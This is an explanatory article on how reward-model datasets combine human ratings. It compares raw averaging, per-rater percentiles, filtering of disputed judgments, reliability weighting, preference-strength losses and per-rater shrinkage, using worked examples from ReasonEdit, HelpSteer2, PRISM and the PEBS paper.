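A robot's teacher rates alone and can rewatch old clips. Builders of reward-model datasets more often hire a small panel of trained raters and have three to five of them score each item on a five-point scale. Many items then receive identical scores, and one unusual rater can shift an item's average a lot.

The simplest treatment is to average the raw ratings. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* had three annotators score each generated image for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality, then averaged the three scores. All three gave the same score in about 25% of cases, and their scores were at most one point apart in about 85%. Such close agreement leaves little for standardisation to correct, although raters who all stay near the middle of the scale would produce similar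 figures.

Averaging also assumes every step on the scale is the same size. Suppose two raters give one answer a 1 and a 5, and give another answer two 3s. Both answers average 3. If the step from 4 to 5 is twice as large as the others, the first answer is better, at 3.5 to 3. If the step from 1 to 2 is twice as large instead, the first answer drops to 2.5 and the second is better. Dataset builders have tried to improve on plain averages by converting ratings to ranks, discarding or down-weighting conflicting judgments, and asking for comparisons instead of ratings.

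### Percentiles within each rater

*ReasonEdit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for written critiques of edited images. Nine AI models wrote the critiques, each working from an original image, an editing instruction and the edited result. Five trained raters scored 113,898 of these critiques from 1 to 5 for logicality, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers excluded one rater because that person gave mostly high scores with almost no variation, and kept the other four.

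They replaced each remaining score with its percentile among the same rater's scores. If $P_i(x)$ is the share of rater $i$'s scores that are $x$ or lower, the percentile of a score $x$ is

$$P_i'(x) = \frac{P_i(x-1) + P_i(x)}{2},$$

which counts half of the critiques with the same score as lower. The researchers averaged the raters' percentiles for each critique to get $\bar P$, and trained the reward model to predict $\Phi^{-1}(\bar P)$. This last function, the probit, converts a percentile into the matching number of standard deviations above or below the mean of a normal distribution.

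As an example, take a lenient rater, Hugo, and a strict one, Ines, who have scored the same large set of critiques.

| Share of scores | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 0% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| Ines | 10% | 20% | 35% | 25% | 10% |

Hugo's 5 covers the 40th to the 100th percentile, so it becomes 0.70. Ines's 5 covers only the top tenth, so it becomes 0.95. A critique that both rate 5 has an average percentile of 0.825 and a training target of 0.93.

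| Hugo | Ines | Raw average | Average z-score | Average percentile | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.22 | 0.825 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.738 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.613 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 0.33 | 0.588 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.19 | 0.525 | 0.06 |

The raw averages contain two ties. Z-scores and percentiles both break them, and they put the five critiques in the same order.

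Percentiles also give each step a size, equal to the share of critiques it passes. Going from 4 to 5 adds 0.425 to Hugo's percentile and 0.175 to Ines's, because Hugo placed far more critiques around that boundary. This is reasonable if a rater's crowded scores hide many real differences in quality, but the ratings don't confirm that they do.

The absolute level of the scores disappears, as it does with z-scores. The raters' instructions described a 4 for accuracy as a critique with only small inaccuracies, but in the example two 4s become 0.06, almost exactly the middle of the transformed scale. If every critique in the collection became better and the raters raised all their scores to match, the targets would not change.

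Chen and colleagues chose percentiles because the raw scores weren't normally distributed, which they say violates an assumption of z-scoring. But subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation works for any distribution with some spread, and the z-scores keep the original lopsided shape. The probit doesn't guarantee normal targets either. The targets would be normal if the average percentiles were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which would require the raters to agree perfectly. When raters disagree, their average percentiles bunch around 0.5, so the targets have a narrower spread.

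The design does avoid the main problem of the translation contests. All the raters scored the same critiques, so differences between their distributions can't come from which items each person rated. With over 100,000 scores per person, estimation error is negligible too. It is still unclear whether Hugo gives 60% of critiques a 5 out of habit or because he thinks they deserve it.

### The rater with almost no variance

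Z-scoring magnifies a nearly constant rater's few deviations, as it did for the WMT annotator who hardly moved the slider. Suppose someone gives a 5 to 98% of critiques and a 4 to the other 2%. The standard deviation is 0.14, so each 4 has a z-score of -7. In a panel of five, it lowers the critique's average by 1.4 standard deviations. With percentile ranks, the same 4 scores 0.01 and the rater's usual 5 scores 0.51, so the 4 lowers the panel average by only 0.10. Ranks therefore reduce the effect of such a rater, which makes excluding them less urgent.

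The exclusion still looks justified. The critiques came from models as different as GPT-5 Mini and the much older LLaVA-1.6-7B, and the other four raters broadly agreed about which were better. Someone who saw almost no difference between the critiques probably wasn't reading closely. But Chen and colleagues say they also used this rater's feedback when they later selected and edited the best critiques, so a rater's feedback may be useful even when their scores are not.

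The four remaining raters worked so quickly that habit could easily have influenced their scores. They spent about 900 hours on scoring. If that is the total for all four, they had about seven seconds each time to compare two images, read a critique and choose three scores. If each of them spent 900 hours, they had about 28 seconds.

### How much there was to correct

Chen and colleagues measured agreement after the exclusion. Kendall's W, which compares only the order in which raters place the items, was between 0.69 and 0.80 on the three criteria. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was between 0.56 and 0.69.

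The first range looks clearly higher, but W has a different starting point. For four raters whose rankings are unrelated, it is 0.25 rather than 0. The average rank correlation between two raters, $\bar r$, follows from

$$\bar r = \frac{4W-1}{3},$$

which gives 0.59 to 0.73. If the intraclass correlation describes a single rater's scores, as it usually does, then the raters agreed on the actual numbers almost as well as on the order. Their offsets and spreads were doing little harm once the fifth person had gone.

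This fits Chen and colleagues' claim that their method was "slightly superior" to raw averages and z-scores in leave-one-out tests, which correlate one rater's scores with the combined scores of the rest. They give no figures for these tests in the paper or its appendix. The tests also measure agreement between raters, not the reward model's performance, and they report no reward model trained on raw averages or z-scores for comparison.

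On held-out critiques, the reward model's rank correlations with the human targets were 0.90 for logicality, 0.93 for accuracy and 0.94 for usefulness, compared with 0.84, 0.86 and 0.87 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini was not trained on these raters' scores and had to answer with whole numbers from 1 to 5, so the gap shows the benefit of training on the panel's ratings more than the benefit of percentiles.

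Whether the lost level matters depends on how the scores are used. Chen and colleagues used the reward model to train another model that writes critiques. Their training method generates four critiques of the same edit and compares each one's reward with the average of the four, so adding a constant to every reward would change nothing. They also selected good critiques as training examples, requiring human scores above 0.7 on every criterion. If that 0.7 is an average percentile, a critique with 4s from Hugo and Ines fails, although both considered it largely accurate. The best critiques in a terrible collection would pass. The researchers had people review the selected texts, which is a sensible safeguard.

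### Keeping the closest three judgments

HelpSteer2 does not correct for how each annotator uses the scale. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators rate each chatbot answer, removed outlying ratings and averaged the rest. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer, had only one annotator per answer, so nobody could tell whether a rating was unusual. Agreement between annotators on helpfulness in HelpSteer2, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.791.

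The later preference judgments ran from -3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues also kept only the closest three of these per task, and discarded the task if those three were still too far apart. For example, if the judgments were -3, -1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be -1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would discard the task. This rule removed 10% of tasks. They also discarded tasks whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the total, which raised kappa from 0.843 to its final 0.878.

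Some of the rise in agreement is automatic. If five people each typed a random number between 0 and 100 for each item, three of them chosen in advance would span 50 points on average, but the closest three would span only about 19. The closest three would also fall in different parts of the scale for different items, so an agreement coefficient would be well above zero even though the numbers were random.

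Filtering also handles harsh raters differently from standardising. Suppose five annotators rate an answer 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2. The raw average is 3.2, but averaging only the three closest ratings gives 4. Discarding the two low ratings works well if both annotators give a 2 to most answers that others rate 4. But if they usually give 4s as well and have noticed a factual error here, the filter removes the only evidence of it. A z-score would distinguish these cases because it compares each 2 with the same person's other ratings, whereas the filter uses only the ratings of one item at a time.

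Filtering, unlike the percentile method, has been tested directly on a reward model. A model trained on the fully filtered data scored 93.7 on RewardBench. When Wang and colleagues put the widely disputed tasks back, the score fell to 92.7, and when they also used every judgment instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3. The second drop may be noise, since retraining without 42 prompts that resembled test prompts also moved the score by 0.4. The first drop is better evidence that the disputed tasks were hurting the model. But RewardBench consists of pairs in which one answer counts as correct, so it can't measure what the model lost on questions where people reasonably differ.

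### Giving disputed pairs less weight

Reducing a judgment's influence is gentler than deleting it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating each annotator's reliability and giving disputed pairs less weight in training.

Their method turns an annotator's scores for two answers into a vote for the first, a vote for the second, or a tie, so the annotator's offset cancels. The method then assumes that each pair has a true label $t$ that nobody observes, and describes annotator $j$ by the probabilities

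$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = P(\text{annotator } j \text{ votes } k \mid \text{the true label is } t).$$

It alternates between two calculations until the results settle:

1. Use the current probabilities to work out how likely each label is for every pair.
2. Use those likely labels to update each annotator's probabilities.

An annotator's reliability is their average probability of voting for the true label. The full set of probabilities can also show how they use the scale. For example, someone who gives nearly every answer a 3 or a 4 will produce many ties, and the probabilities can show that their ties carry little information.

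The method drops pairs whose most likely label is a tie. It weights each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable annotators agree:

$$w = \tfrac12\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the votes, which is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they are evenly split, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. With $\lambda = 1$ and five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a four-to-one vote gets 0.64 and a three-to-two vote gets 0.51. The weight never falls below one half, so even the most disputed pair that remains has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

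Most of the change therefore comes from the relabelling, so the method is largely another filter, even though it is described in terms of weights. The share of pairs labelled as ties rose from 12% under ordinary pooling to 29% in MultiPref, a preference dataset with 227 annotators, and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2.

Huang and colleagues tested it with several training methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges whether a chatbot's answers are better than GPT-4's. With a correction for answer length, the open model Llama 3 8B won 35.6% of the time after ordinary DPO on MultiPref and 38.3% with the new method. It won 37.5% with only the relabelling and 35.8% with only the weights.

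HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed ratings as one annotator's, all the second-listed ratings as another's, and so on. Their method still achieved a win rate of 31.8%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary DPO. They argue that ratings differ systematically by position, which makes the positions useful substitutes for annotators. A simpler explanation is that dropping disputed pairs helps whether or not the method can identify reliable annotators. The improvement over the original model was also modest. That model had won 30.3% before any of this training, so ordinary DPO made it worse and the new method raised its win rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

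As in the joint model of viewers, someone with a consistent minority view looks unreliable. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden label is a statistical summary and needn't be the one correct answer, but the calculation still treats it as correct. They also found that the lowest scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had judged very few pairs. Shrinkage would have kept those people's scores closer to the average until there was evidence against them.

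### Strength of preference

Comparisons keep annotators' offsets out of the data. For the HelpSteer2 preference data, the same annotators first rated both answers and then chose between them. They couldn't call the two equally good, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look closely at small differences.

The two kinds of judgment matched well. Preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences came with a rating difference of three or four points. Comparisons mainly added detail where the ratings were close.

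But an annotator who chooses between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" is using a scale again, and the developer has to decide how large its steps are. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the strength $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3. If $\Delta$ is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one, the two training losses are

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

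The margin version treats the strength as a distance, so it keeps pushing the rewards apart until the gap is well over $m$. The scaled version treats a "much better" pair as if it appeared in the data three times. Suppose annotators called an answer much better and the model already scores it 1 higher than the other. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss is 2.13, a heavy penalty for a pair the model has in the right order.

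On RewardBench, only the scaled version improved on the plain one. So preference strength helped when it determined how much a pair counted, but not when it set a required gap between rewards.

Wang and Shah's proof counts against the view that only the order of a person's ratings is meaningful, and the reward models are practical evidence against it. Regression on the helpfulness ratings beat the plain Bradley-Terry model, which used only the direction of each preference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the annotations matters less than whether training uses all the information in them.

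They got the best score, 93.7, by training on ratings first and scaled preferences second. Using pairs derived from the original ratings in the second stage instead gave 92.9, no better than the ratings alone, and training on preferences first and ratings second gave 92.2. Collected preferences also worked better than derived pairs for training a chatbot directly with DPO, with a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 40.4% compared with 32.6%.

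Comparisons show which of two answers is better, but not how good either one is. The regression model's predictions usually lie between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful). The best Bradley-Terry model gave rewards from -33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and an answer with a reward of -15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. A developer can use the regression model to reject every answer below a chosen standard, while the Bradley-Terry model is suitable only for ranking answers to the same prompt.

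### Ratings and preferences on the same 720 items

Many researchers also prefer comparisons because they expect people to agree on them more often. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, each with two possible responses. Their annotators were 33 computer science students. Each student rated responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, compared the two responses in each pair. In the comparisons, students said either that one response was a little or much better, or that they had no preference. Two students judged each item.

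| Agreement between two students | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the rating, or on the strength of preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same choice of response, or both neutral | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa on the choice | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format was clearly better. For the ratings, the second and third rows use the difference between one student's two scores, which removes that student's offset. Agreement on which response was better was still only moderate, so most of the disagreement did not come from differences in leniency, and centring the ratings would not have changed it.

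Each student made the same choice in both formats only 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students agreed within one format. The difference is clearer in weighted kappa, which penalises opposite choices more than a choice paired with a neutral answer. It was 0.50 for one student across formats and about 0.4 for two students within one. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and preferences may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing.

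That may explain why pooling the two formats didn't help. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings to preferences and treated them as extra votes, Krippendorff's alpha rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. Wang and colleagues had gained from combining formats, but they used them in separate training stages and did not assume that ratings and preferences measure the same thing.

The students' instructions were deliberately vague and asked about "quality" without defining it, so a trained panel with a detailed guide would probably agree more. The experiment also measured agreement without training a reward model. Filtering out every item on which the two students differed by three points or more raised kappa to 0.70 for ratings and 0.72 for preferences, but the two sets of removed items had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean they were identical. A dataset builder who discards disputed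 items would therefore remove mostly different ones depending on whether the annotators had given ratings or preferences.

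## Chat model ratings from 1,500 people: correcting each rater with little data

Chen and colleagues had four raters who each scored more than 100,000 critiques, enough to establish how each person uses the scale. By contrast, in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, about 1,400 people gave an average of 49 ratings each, and they hardly ever rated the same answer. Any correction for individual raters therefore has to work with little data per person and almost no overlap between raters.

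### A slider without numbers

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. All of them answered a survey about their background and values, and 1,396 then talked with chatbots. Each participant opened a conversation and received up to four answers, each from a different model in a pool of 21. They rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the interface recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest, which gave two answers per turn for them to rate.

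The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. They gave no guide to what makes an answer good, because they wanted people's own opinions. The 68,371 ratings have a mean of 65.1 and a standard deviation of 29.3.

Hiding the number seems to have prevented the clustering around tick marks that Knowles and Lo saw in translation ratings. The PRISM ratings are spread smoothly over the scale except for spikes at 1, 50 and 100. A 1 or a 100 means the rater pushed the slider all the way to one end, and a 50 can mean they never moved it.

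Some participants received identical answers to a prompt from two or more models, and their ratings of those answers show how precisely people placed the slider. In 44 such cases, one person's ratings of the same text differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median difference of 1. In 40 cases where different people rated the same answer to the same prompt, their highest and lowest ratings were 35.4 points apart on average. Eight people who typed "hello" and read "Hello! How can I assist you today?" gave it ratings from 21 to 100.

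The gap between 5.8 and 35.4 shows that ratings vary far more between people than from accidental slips in entering them. But it makes each person's opinions look more stable than they are, because the duplicate answers usually appeared side by side and participants could see that they were the same. The robot teachers in Yu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rated old clips again after a hundred others.

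The design also affects each person's average. Ratings rose and covered a narrower range after the first turn, because by then people were talking to the model they liked best. Suppose someone gives opening answers 55 on average and later answers 80. In a two-turn conversation, they rate four opening answers and two later ones, for an average of 63. In a ten-turn conversation, they rate four opening answers and eighteen later ones, for an average of 75. Centring on all the ratings would put a typical opening answer 8 points below average in the first case and 20 below in the second, although the person's standards are the same. Kirk and colleagues also tried normalising the opening ratings separately, which avoids this problem.

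### The pessimist's prompts

In considering whether to standardise, Kirk and colleagues imagine two participants, an optimist who gives scores in the 70s and a pessimist who never goes above 20. The pessimist may just use the slider differently, in which case z-scoring is the right correction. Or the pessimist may come from a community whose concerns all the models handle badly, in which case z-scoring hides the evidence of that failure. The researchers conclude that they can't tell the two explanations apart from their data.

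This is harder than the case of Cara, who rated the same answers as everyone else, because the pessimist wrote different prompts. A low average can therefore come from habit, a stricter opinion, or prompts that the models answered worse.

The researchers wanted to rank the models, and normalising the ratings hardly changed the order. The rankings from raw and normalised averages had a rank correlation of 1.0. The interface had picked the opening models at random, so each model was rated by a similar mix of generous and harsh raters, as in the balanced translation contests.

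Their main ranking avoids the problem by using only which of two answers the same person rated higher in the same turn. It counts differences of up to five points as ties, a margin they chose partly because of the duplicate answers.

One analysis did depend on comparing ratings between people. The researchers asked how satisfied different groups would be if a small sample of people chose one chatbot for everybody. Measuring satisfaction by average rating assumes that everyone uses the slider in the same way, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers also measured it by how often people chose that chatbot's answer, which avoids this assumption, and the results were similar. Both measures also showed that people were far from agreeing. Even the most popular model in the United States was chosen only 45% of the time when it appeared among the opening answers.

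### A line for each rater

When predicting what a particular person will think of an answer, the reason for that person's low average matters less. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, uses per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage to correct a reward model's predictions separately for each PRISM participant.

Raj first trained an ordinary reward model on 26,876 preference pairs, starting from the open language model Qwen2.5-7B. Because participants wrote their own prompts, two answers to the same prompt normally have the same rater, so offsets cancel within these pairs. The reward model gives answer $i$ a score $r_i$ that is the same whoever reads it. The second step fits a straight line from that score to each person's ratings:

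$$y_{ij} = \alpha_j r_i + \beta_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the person's offset, $e_{ij}$ is the remaining error, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is how many points the person's rating rises when the reward score rises by one.

Z-scoring changes the labels before training, whereas PEBS leaves both the labels and the trained reward model unchanged and adds the person's level to the model's output. It would therefore predict that Cara will give low numbers. This keeps level disagreement, but only for people whose earlier ratings are available. A developer who wants a single score for everyone still has to decide whose line to use.

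The reward score also replaces the shared items that connected viewers in the video tests, but it's a weak substitute. Training on pairs of answers to the same prompt shows which answer is better, but provides little information about how answers to different prompts compare. If the pessimist asks questions that every model handles badly, much of that difficulty gets counted in the pessimist's offset.

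### Working out the shrinkage

A line fitted to six ratings can be badly wrong. PEBS therefore mixes each person's own estimate with the population's. For the slope, the formula is

$$\hat\alpha_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j},$$

and the offset has one of the same form. $V_j$ is the sampling variance, or how much the person's estimate would vary if they had rated a different handful of answers. $\tau^2$ is how much people's true slopes vary. The method estimates it by taking the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracting the average sampling variance. When people differ a lot and their ratings are plentiful, $\omega_j$ is close to 1 and the person's own estimate counts for nearly everything. When the ratings are few, $\omega_j$ falls and the population's value takes over.

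On PRISM, Raj estimates that $\tau^2$ is 115.7 for offsets and 26.2 for slopes, and that single ratings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 23.5. The method centres the reward scores within each person's data, so the estimated offset is the person's average rating, with a sampling variance of $23.5^2/n$ for $n$ ratings. The slope's sampling variance is $23.5^2/n$ divided by the variance of the reward scores, which is set to 1 in the table. The last column is for someone whose ratings average 45 in a population that averages 65.

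| Ratings | Sampling variance | Weight for offset | Weight for slope | Shrunk average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92.0 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 53.9 |
| 20 | 27.6 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 48.9 |
| 49 | 11.3 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 46.8 |
| 144 | 3.8 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 45.6 |

(PRISM participants in the analysis gave between 6 and 144 ratings.)

With six ratings, PEBS moves a little over half the way from 65 to 45, and with 49 ratings it moves nine tenths of the way. Slopes stay closer to the population's value because people differ less in slope and a slope is harder to estimate.

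Shrinkage needs a good estimate of how much raters vary, which takes many raters rather than many ratings from each. In Raj's simulations with 1,394 raters, estimating the variation in slopes rather than knowing it raised the slope error by only about 0.2%. With only four raters, the estimate of $\tau^2$ would be little better than a guess.

### Prediction errors on PRISM

Raj tested the method on the 1,394 people who had given at least six ratings. He divided each person's ratings into five parts, fitted the lines on four of them and predicted the fifth, then repeated this for every part. Error is measured as root mean squared error, in points on the 100-point scale.

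| Correction to the reward model's output | Error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each person | 23.73 | -7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | -8.6% |

The paper's figures show that separate fits achieve about four fifths of the reduction in held-out error, although according to the text they increase it. Shrinkage adds the remaining 0.4 points. This gain is small but widespread, since 77.3% of people had a lower error with shrinkage than with a separately fitted line.

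Shrinkage matters more when ratings are scarce. When Raj reduced the number of ratings per person, shrinkage beat the common line from five ratings upwards, while separate lines only matched it at 20. The variance estimates make these thresholds plausible. The sampling variance of a person's average falls below the true variation between people at about five ratings, but the same comparison for slopes requires about 21. A separate line has to estimate both the average and the slope, and a few answers with similar reward scores can produce an absurdly steep slope.

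With about three ratings per person, shrinkage did worse than the common line. With ideal weights, this shouldn't happen on average, because the correction should stay closer to the common line when there is less data. The weights must therefore have been too high for so few ratings. Raj recommends using the common line until a person has given five ratings.

Most of the improvement comes from offsets. Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for correcting only the slope. The variance estimates imply roughly this balance. For someone with 49 ratings, the expected reduction in squared error, $\omega_j\tau^2$, is about 105 for the offset and 18 for the slope.

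The offset gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information about the answers. If someone usually gives 45, a guess near 45 will beat a guess near 65 whatever the answer is. Most of the 8.6% therefore doesn't show whether the reward model captures that person's taste. Only the slope gain requires a working reward model.

If the estimated variances are right, knowing every person's offset perfectly would only reduce the error from 25.5 points to about 23.1, which is still large. Ratings of identical answers differed by much less than that, so most of the remaining error probably comes from what people liked in particular answers rather than from random noise in their scoring.

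The 8.6% also depends on how the test divides the ratings. When they are divided at random, a person's line can be fitted to ratings from the same conversation as the rating to be predicted. If the topic annoyed the person or the models handled it badly, the other ratings in that conversation reflect it. When Raj trained on each person's earlier ratings and tested on the later ones, the improvement was 7.55%. When the test held out whole conversations, it was 5.88%, which is the better estimate for someone starting a new conversation. The difference suggests that part of what looked like a personal offset came from the conversation.

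### Why pair accuracy cannot change

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it scores the preferred answer in a pair higher. Raj proves that PEBS can't improve that figure as long as every slope is positive. The offset cancels when the two scores are compared, and the slope changes only the size of the gap between them. Z-scoring preserves the order of a person's two ratings for the same reason.

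Suppose two answers have reward scores of 0.4 and -0.2. For a generous rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 65, the predicted ratings are 69 and 63. For a harsh rater with a slope of 4 and an offset of 30, they are 31.6 and 29.2. The first answer has the higher predicted rating for both raters, and the same reasoning applies to picking the best of any number of answers.

One of the 1,394 shrunk slopes was slightly negative, so the condition wasn't met for everybody. It made no measurable difference, and accuracy was 0.6834 both with the common line and with PEBS. (On people whose pairs played no part in its training, the reward model was right 64.0% of the time.)

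PEBS can change the size of the predicted gap, which enters the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward gap of 1 implies that the better answer wins 73% of the time, and doubling the slope raises that to 88%. Raj reports that the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average but hardly changed for the typical pair. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets. Offsets can't be the direct cause because they cancel out of every such pair, so unusual slopes are a better explanation.

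The corrected scale could also affect how a chatbot trains. In a test with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, Raj found that the uncorrected reward collapsed once the chatbot had moved far enough from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not. A smaller slope could have this effect even if it were the same for every rater. PPO usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, and scaling down the reward makes that penalty relatively stronger. Comparing PEBS with one common rescaling would show how much the individual lines contributed.

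### Relabelling the training pairs

In another experiment, Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and then trained new chatbots on them with DPO. Raj measured pair accuracy on the 20% of people whose data was not used in training. Accuracy rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single training run, and by an average of 12.90 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct over seven runs, all of which showed an improvement.

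These are by far the largest practical gains in the paper. Raj argues that the proof about pair accuracy doesn't apply here, because retraining changes both the labels and the model. That's true of the final chatbot, but the proof does apply to the relabelling. If both answers in a pair have the same rater, the corrected rewards pick the same winner as the uncorrected ones, unless that rater has a negative slope. Relabelling with the original reward model would then have produced practically the same training data.

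The improvement may come from replacing people's actual choices with the reward model's more consistent ones, which could help even without correcting for individual raters. The paper doesn't describe the baseline, so the gain can't yet count as evidence for PEBS. It still needs to be measured against a chatbot trained on pairs relabelled by the uncorrected reward model.

### Tests on other data and models

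On PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings from 100 people, PEBS reduced the error by 9.66%. Correcting only the offset or only the slope made predictions worse, but correcting both improved them. PEBS reduced the error on both PRISM and PluriHarms with three different reward models, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

The result on HelpSteer2 was much less stable. The dataset has no annotator identifiers, so Raj treated its five rating criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as five raters. Raj trained reward models on coherence alone or on verbosity alone, then measured how much PEBS reduced the error in predicting coherence.

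| Base model | Trained on coherence | Trained on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% lower | 43% lower |
| Mistral-Small-22B | 20% lower | 42% lower |
| Llama-3-8B | 171% higher | 43% lower |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 110% higher | 43% lower |

The 20% for Mistral comes from a single run and is too uncertain to count as a gain. In the two clear failures, the reward model gave nearly every answer the same coherence score. When a line is fitted to scores that barely vary, a tiny difference between two answers' scores can become a large predicted difference in their ratings. Raj treats the lack of variation as a warning sign rather than an established cause. It would be sensible to check how much a reward model's scores vary before fitting a rater's line to them.

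The failures and the 42% gains both come from five criteria rather than five people, so they show little about human raters. If anything, the high average for "coherence" reflects the answers, since most chatbot answers are coherent.

The method also failed to help on MultiPref, where annotators compare two answers on a five-point scale. Raj's formula uses data from a small pilot to predict the gain, based on the variances and the number of ratings per person. On four other datasets, it was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points. For MultiPref it predicted a reduction of 17.96%, but the actual reduction was 0.47%. Raj explains that the variance estimates assume normally distributed errors, which a few ordered categories don't provide. A developer with coarse preference data therefore can't rely on the formula and needs to test the correction on held-out judgments.

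### People whose predictions got worse

PEBS improved predictions for 1,002 people and worsened them for 392 (28.1%), compared with the common line. Raj presents this as the usual drawback of shrinkage, which suits most people but is wrong for the rare person whose views are truly extreme.

This combines two kinds of harm that affect different people. Consider two participants with six ratings each, both averaging 45. PEBS predicts a long-run average of 53.9 for both, and the common line predicts 65. The first participant's long-run average is 45, so PEBS is 9 points too high but much closer than the common line. The second is a typical person with a long-run average of 65 who happened to see six poor answers, so the common line is right and PEBS is 11 points too low. The people for whom PEBS does worse than the common line are therefore more likely to be ordinary raters with an unrepresentative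 sample. For extreme raters, PEBS does worse only than a line fitted to plenty of their own data. Some people will also be among the 392 by chance, because those with few ratings have little test data too.

The model still harms extreme raters, especially those who gave few ratings. Suppose two people's ratings both average 30, and this reflects their true opinions. The model predicts an average of 33 for the person with 49 ratings and 45 for the person with six. If 40 is the lowest acceptable rating, the model correctly predicts that the first person finds the typical answer unacceptable, but wrongly predicts that the second finds it acceptable. Raj warns that people with few ratings may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups, and recommends checking the results for minority raters wherever extreme views matter to a decision.

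Replacing individual lines with lines for demographic groups wouldn't solve this, because harshness on PRISM varies mostly by individual. Among age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English, only gender had a statistically reliable link to offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation. Kirk and colleagues likewise found only minor differences in ratings between groups.

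### A slope is not just a spread

It's tempting to read the slope as the person's spread, so that a flat line means a narrow range. But the slope of a fitted line is

$$\hat\alpha_j = \rho_j \times \frac{\text{SD of the person's ratings}}{\text{SD of the reward scores}},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the person's ratings and the reward model's scores. Suppose the reward scores have a standard deviation of 1. Someone whose ratings vary by 10 points and correlate with the scores at 0.6 has a slope of 6. So does someone whose ratings vary by 30 points and correlate at only 0.2. The first person shares the reward model's taste and uses little of the slider. The second uses all of it and wants something else from an answer.

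The reward model was trained on everyone's pooled preferences, so a low slope can mean that a rater disagrees with the majority. Shrinkage then pulls that slope toward the population average. Suppose Dan, who ranks answers in the opposite order from everyone else, has a slope of -5 in a population where the average is 10. With six ratings, his shrunk slope is 6.7, so his predicted ratings are highest for the answers he likes least. With 49 ratings, it is about -0.5, which predicts almost no preference either way. Only one PRISM participant ended up with a negative slope, but because of this shrinkage, that is weak evidence that almost everyone shares the same order of preference.

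Raj concludes from a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6 that slopes differ on PRISM mainly because people's values differ, not because their ratings are noisy. A high ratio shows that the slopes differ reliably, but not that values are the reason, because a lasting habit of staying near the middle of the slider would be just as reliable. If values are the main reason, though, "calibration" is a misleading name for adjusting slopes, and shrinking the slopes removes part of the disagreement that PRISM's creators set out to record.

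Some of the ratings may also not reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether people have stable preferences before personalising a reward model. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no view on, and that the same person may answer quite differently a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues give greetings as an example of content that annotators have to rate without any basis for a preference. The eight ratings of "Hello! How can I assist you today?" are consistent with this.

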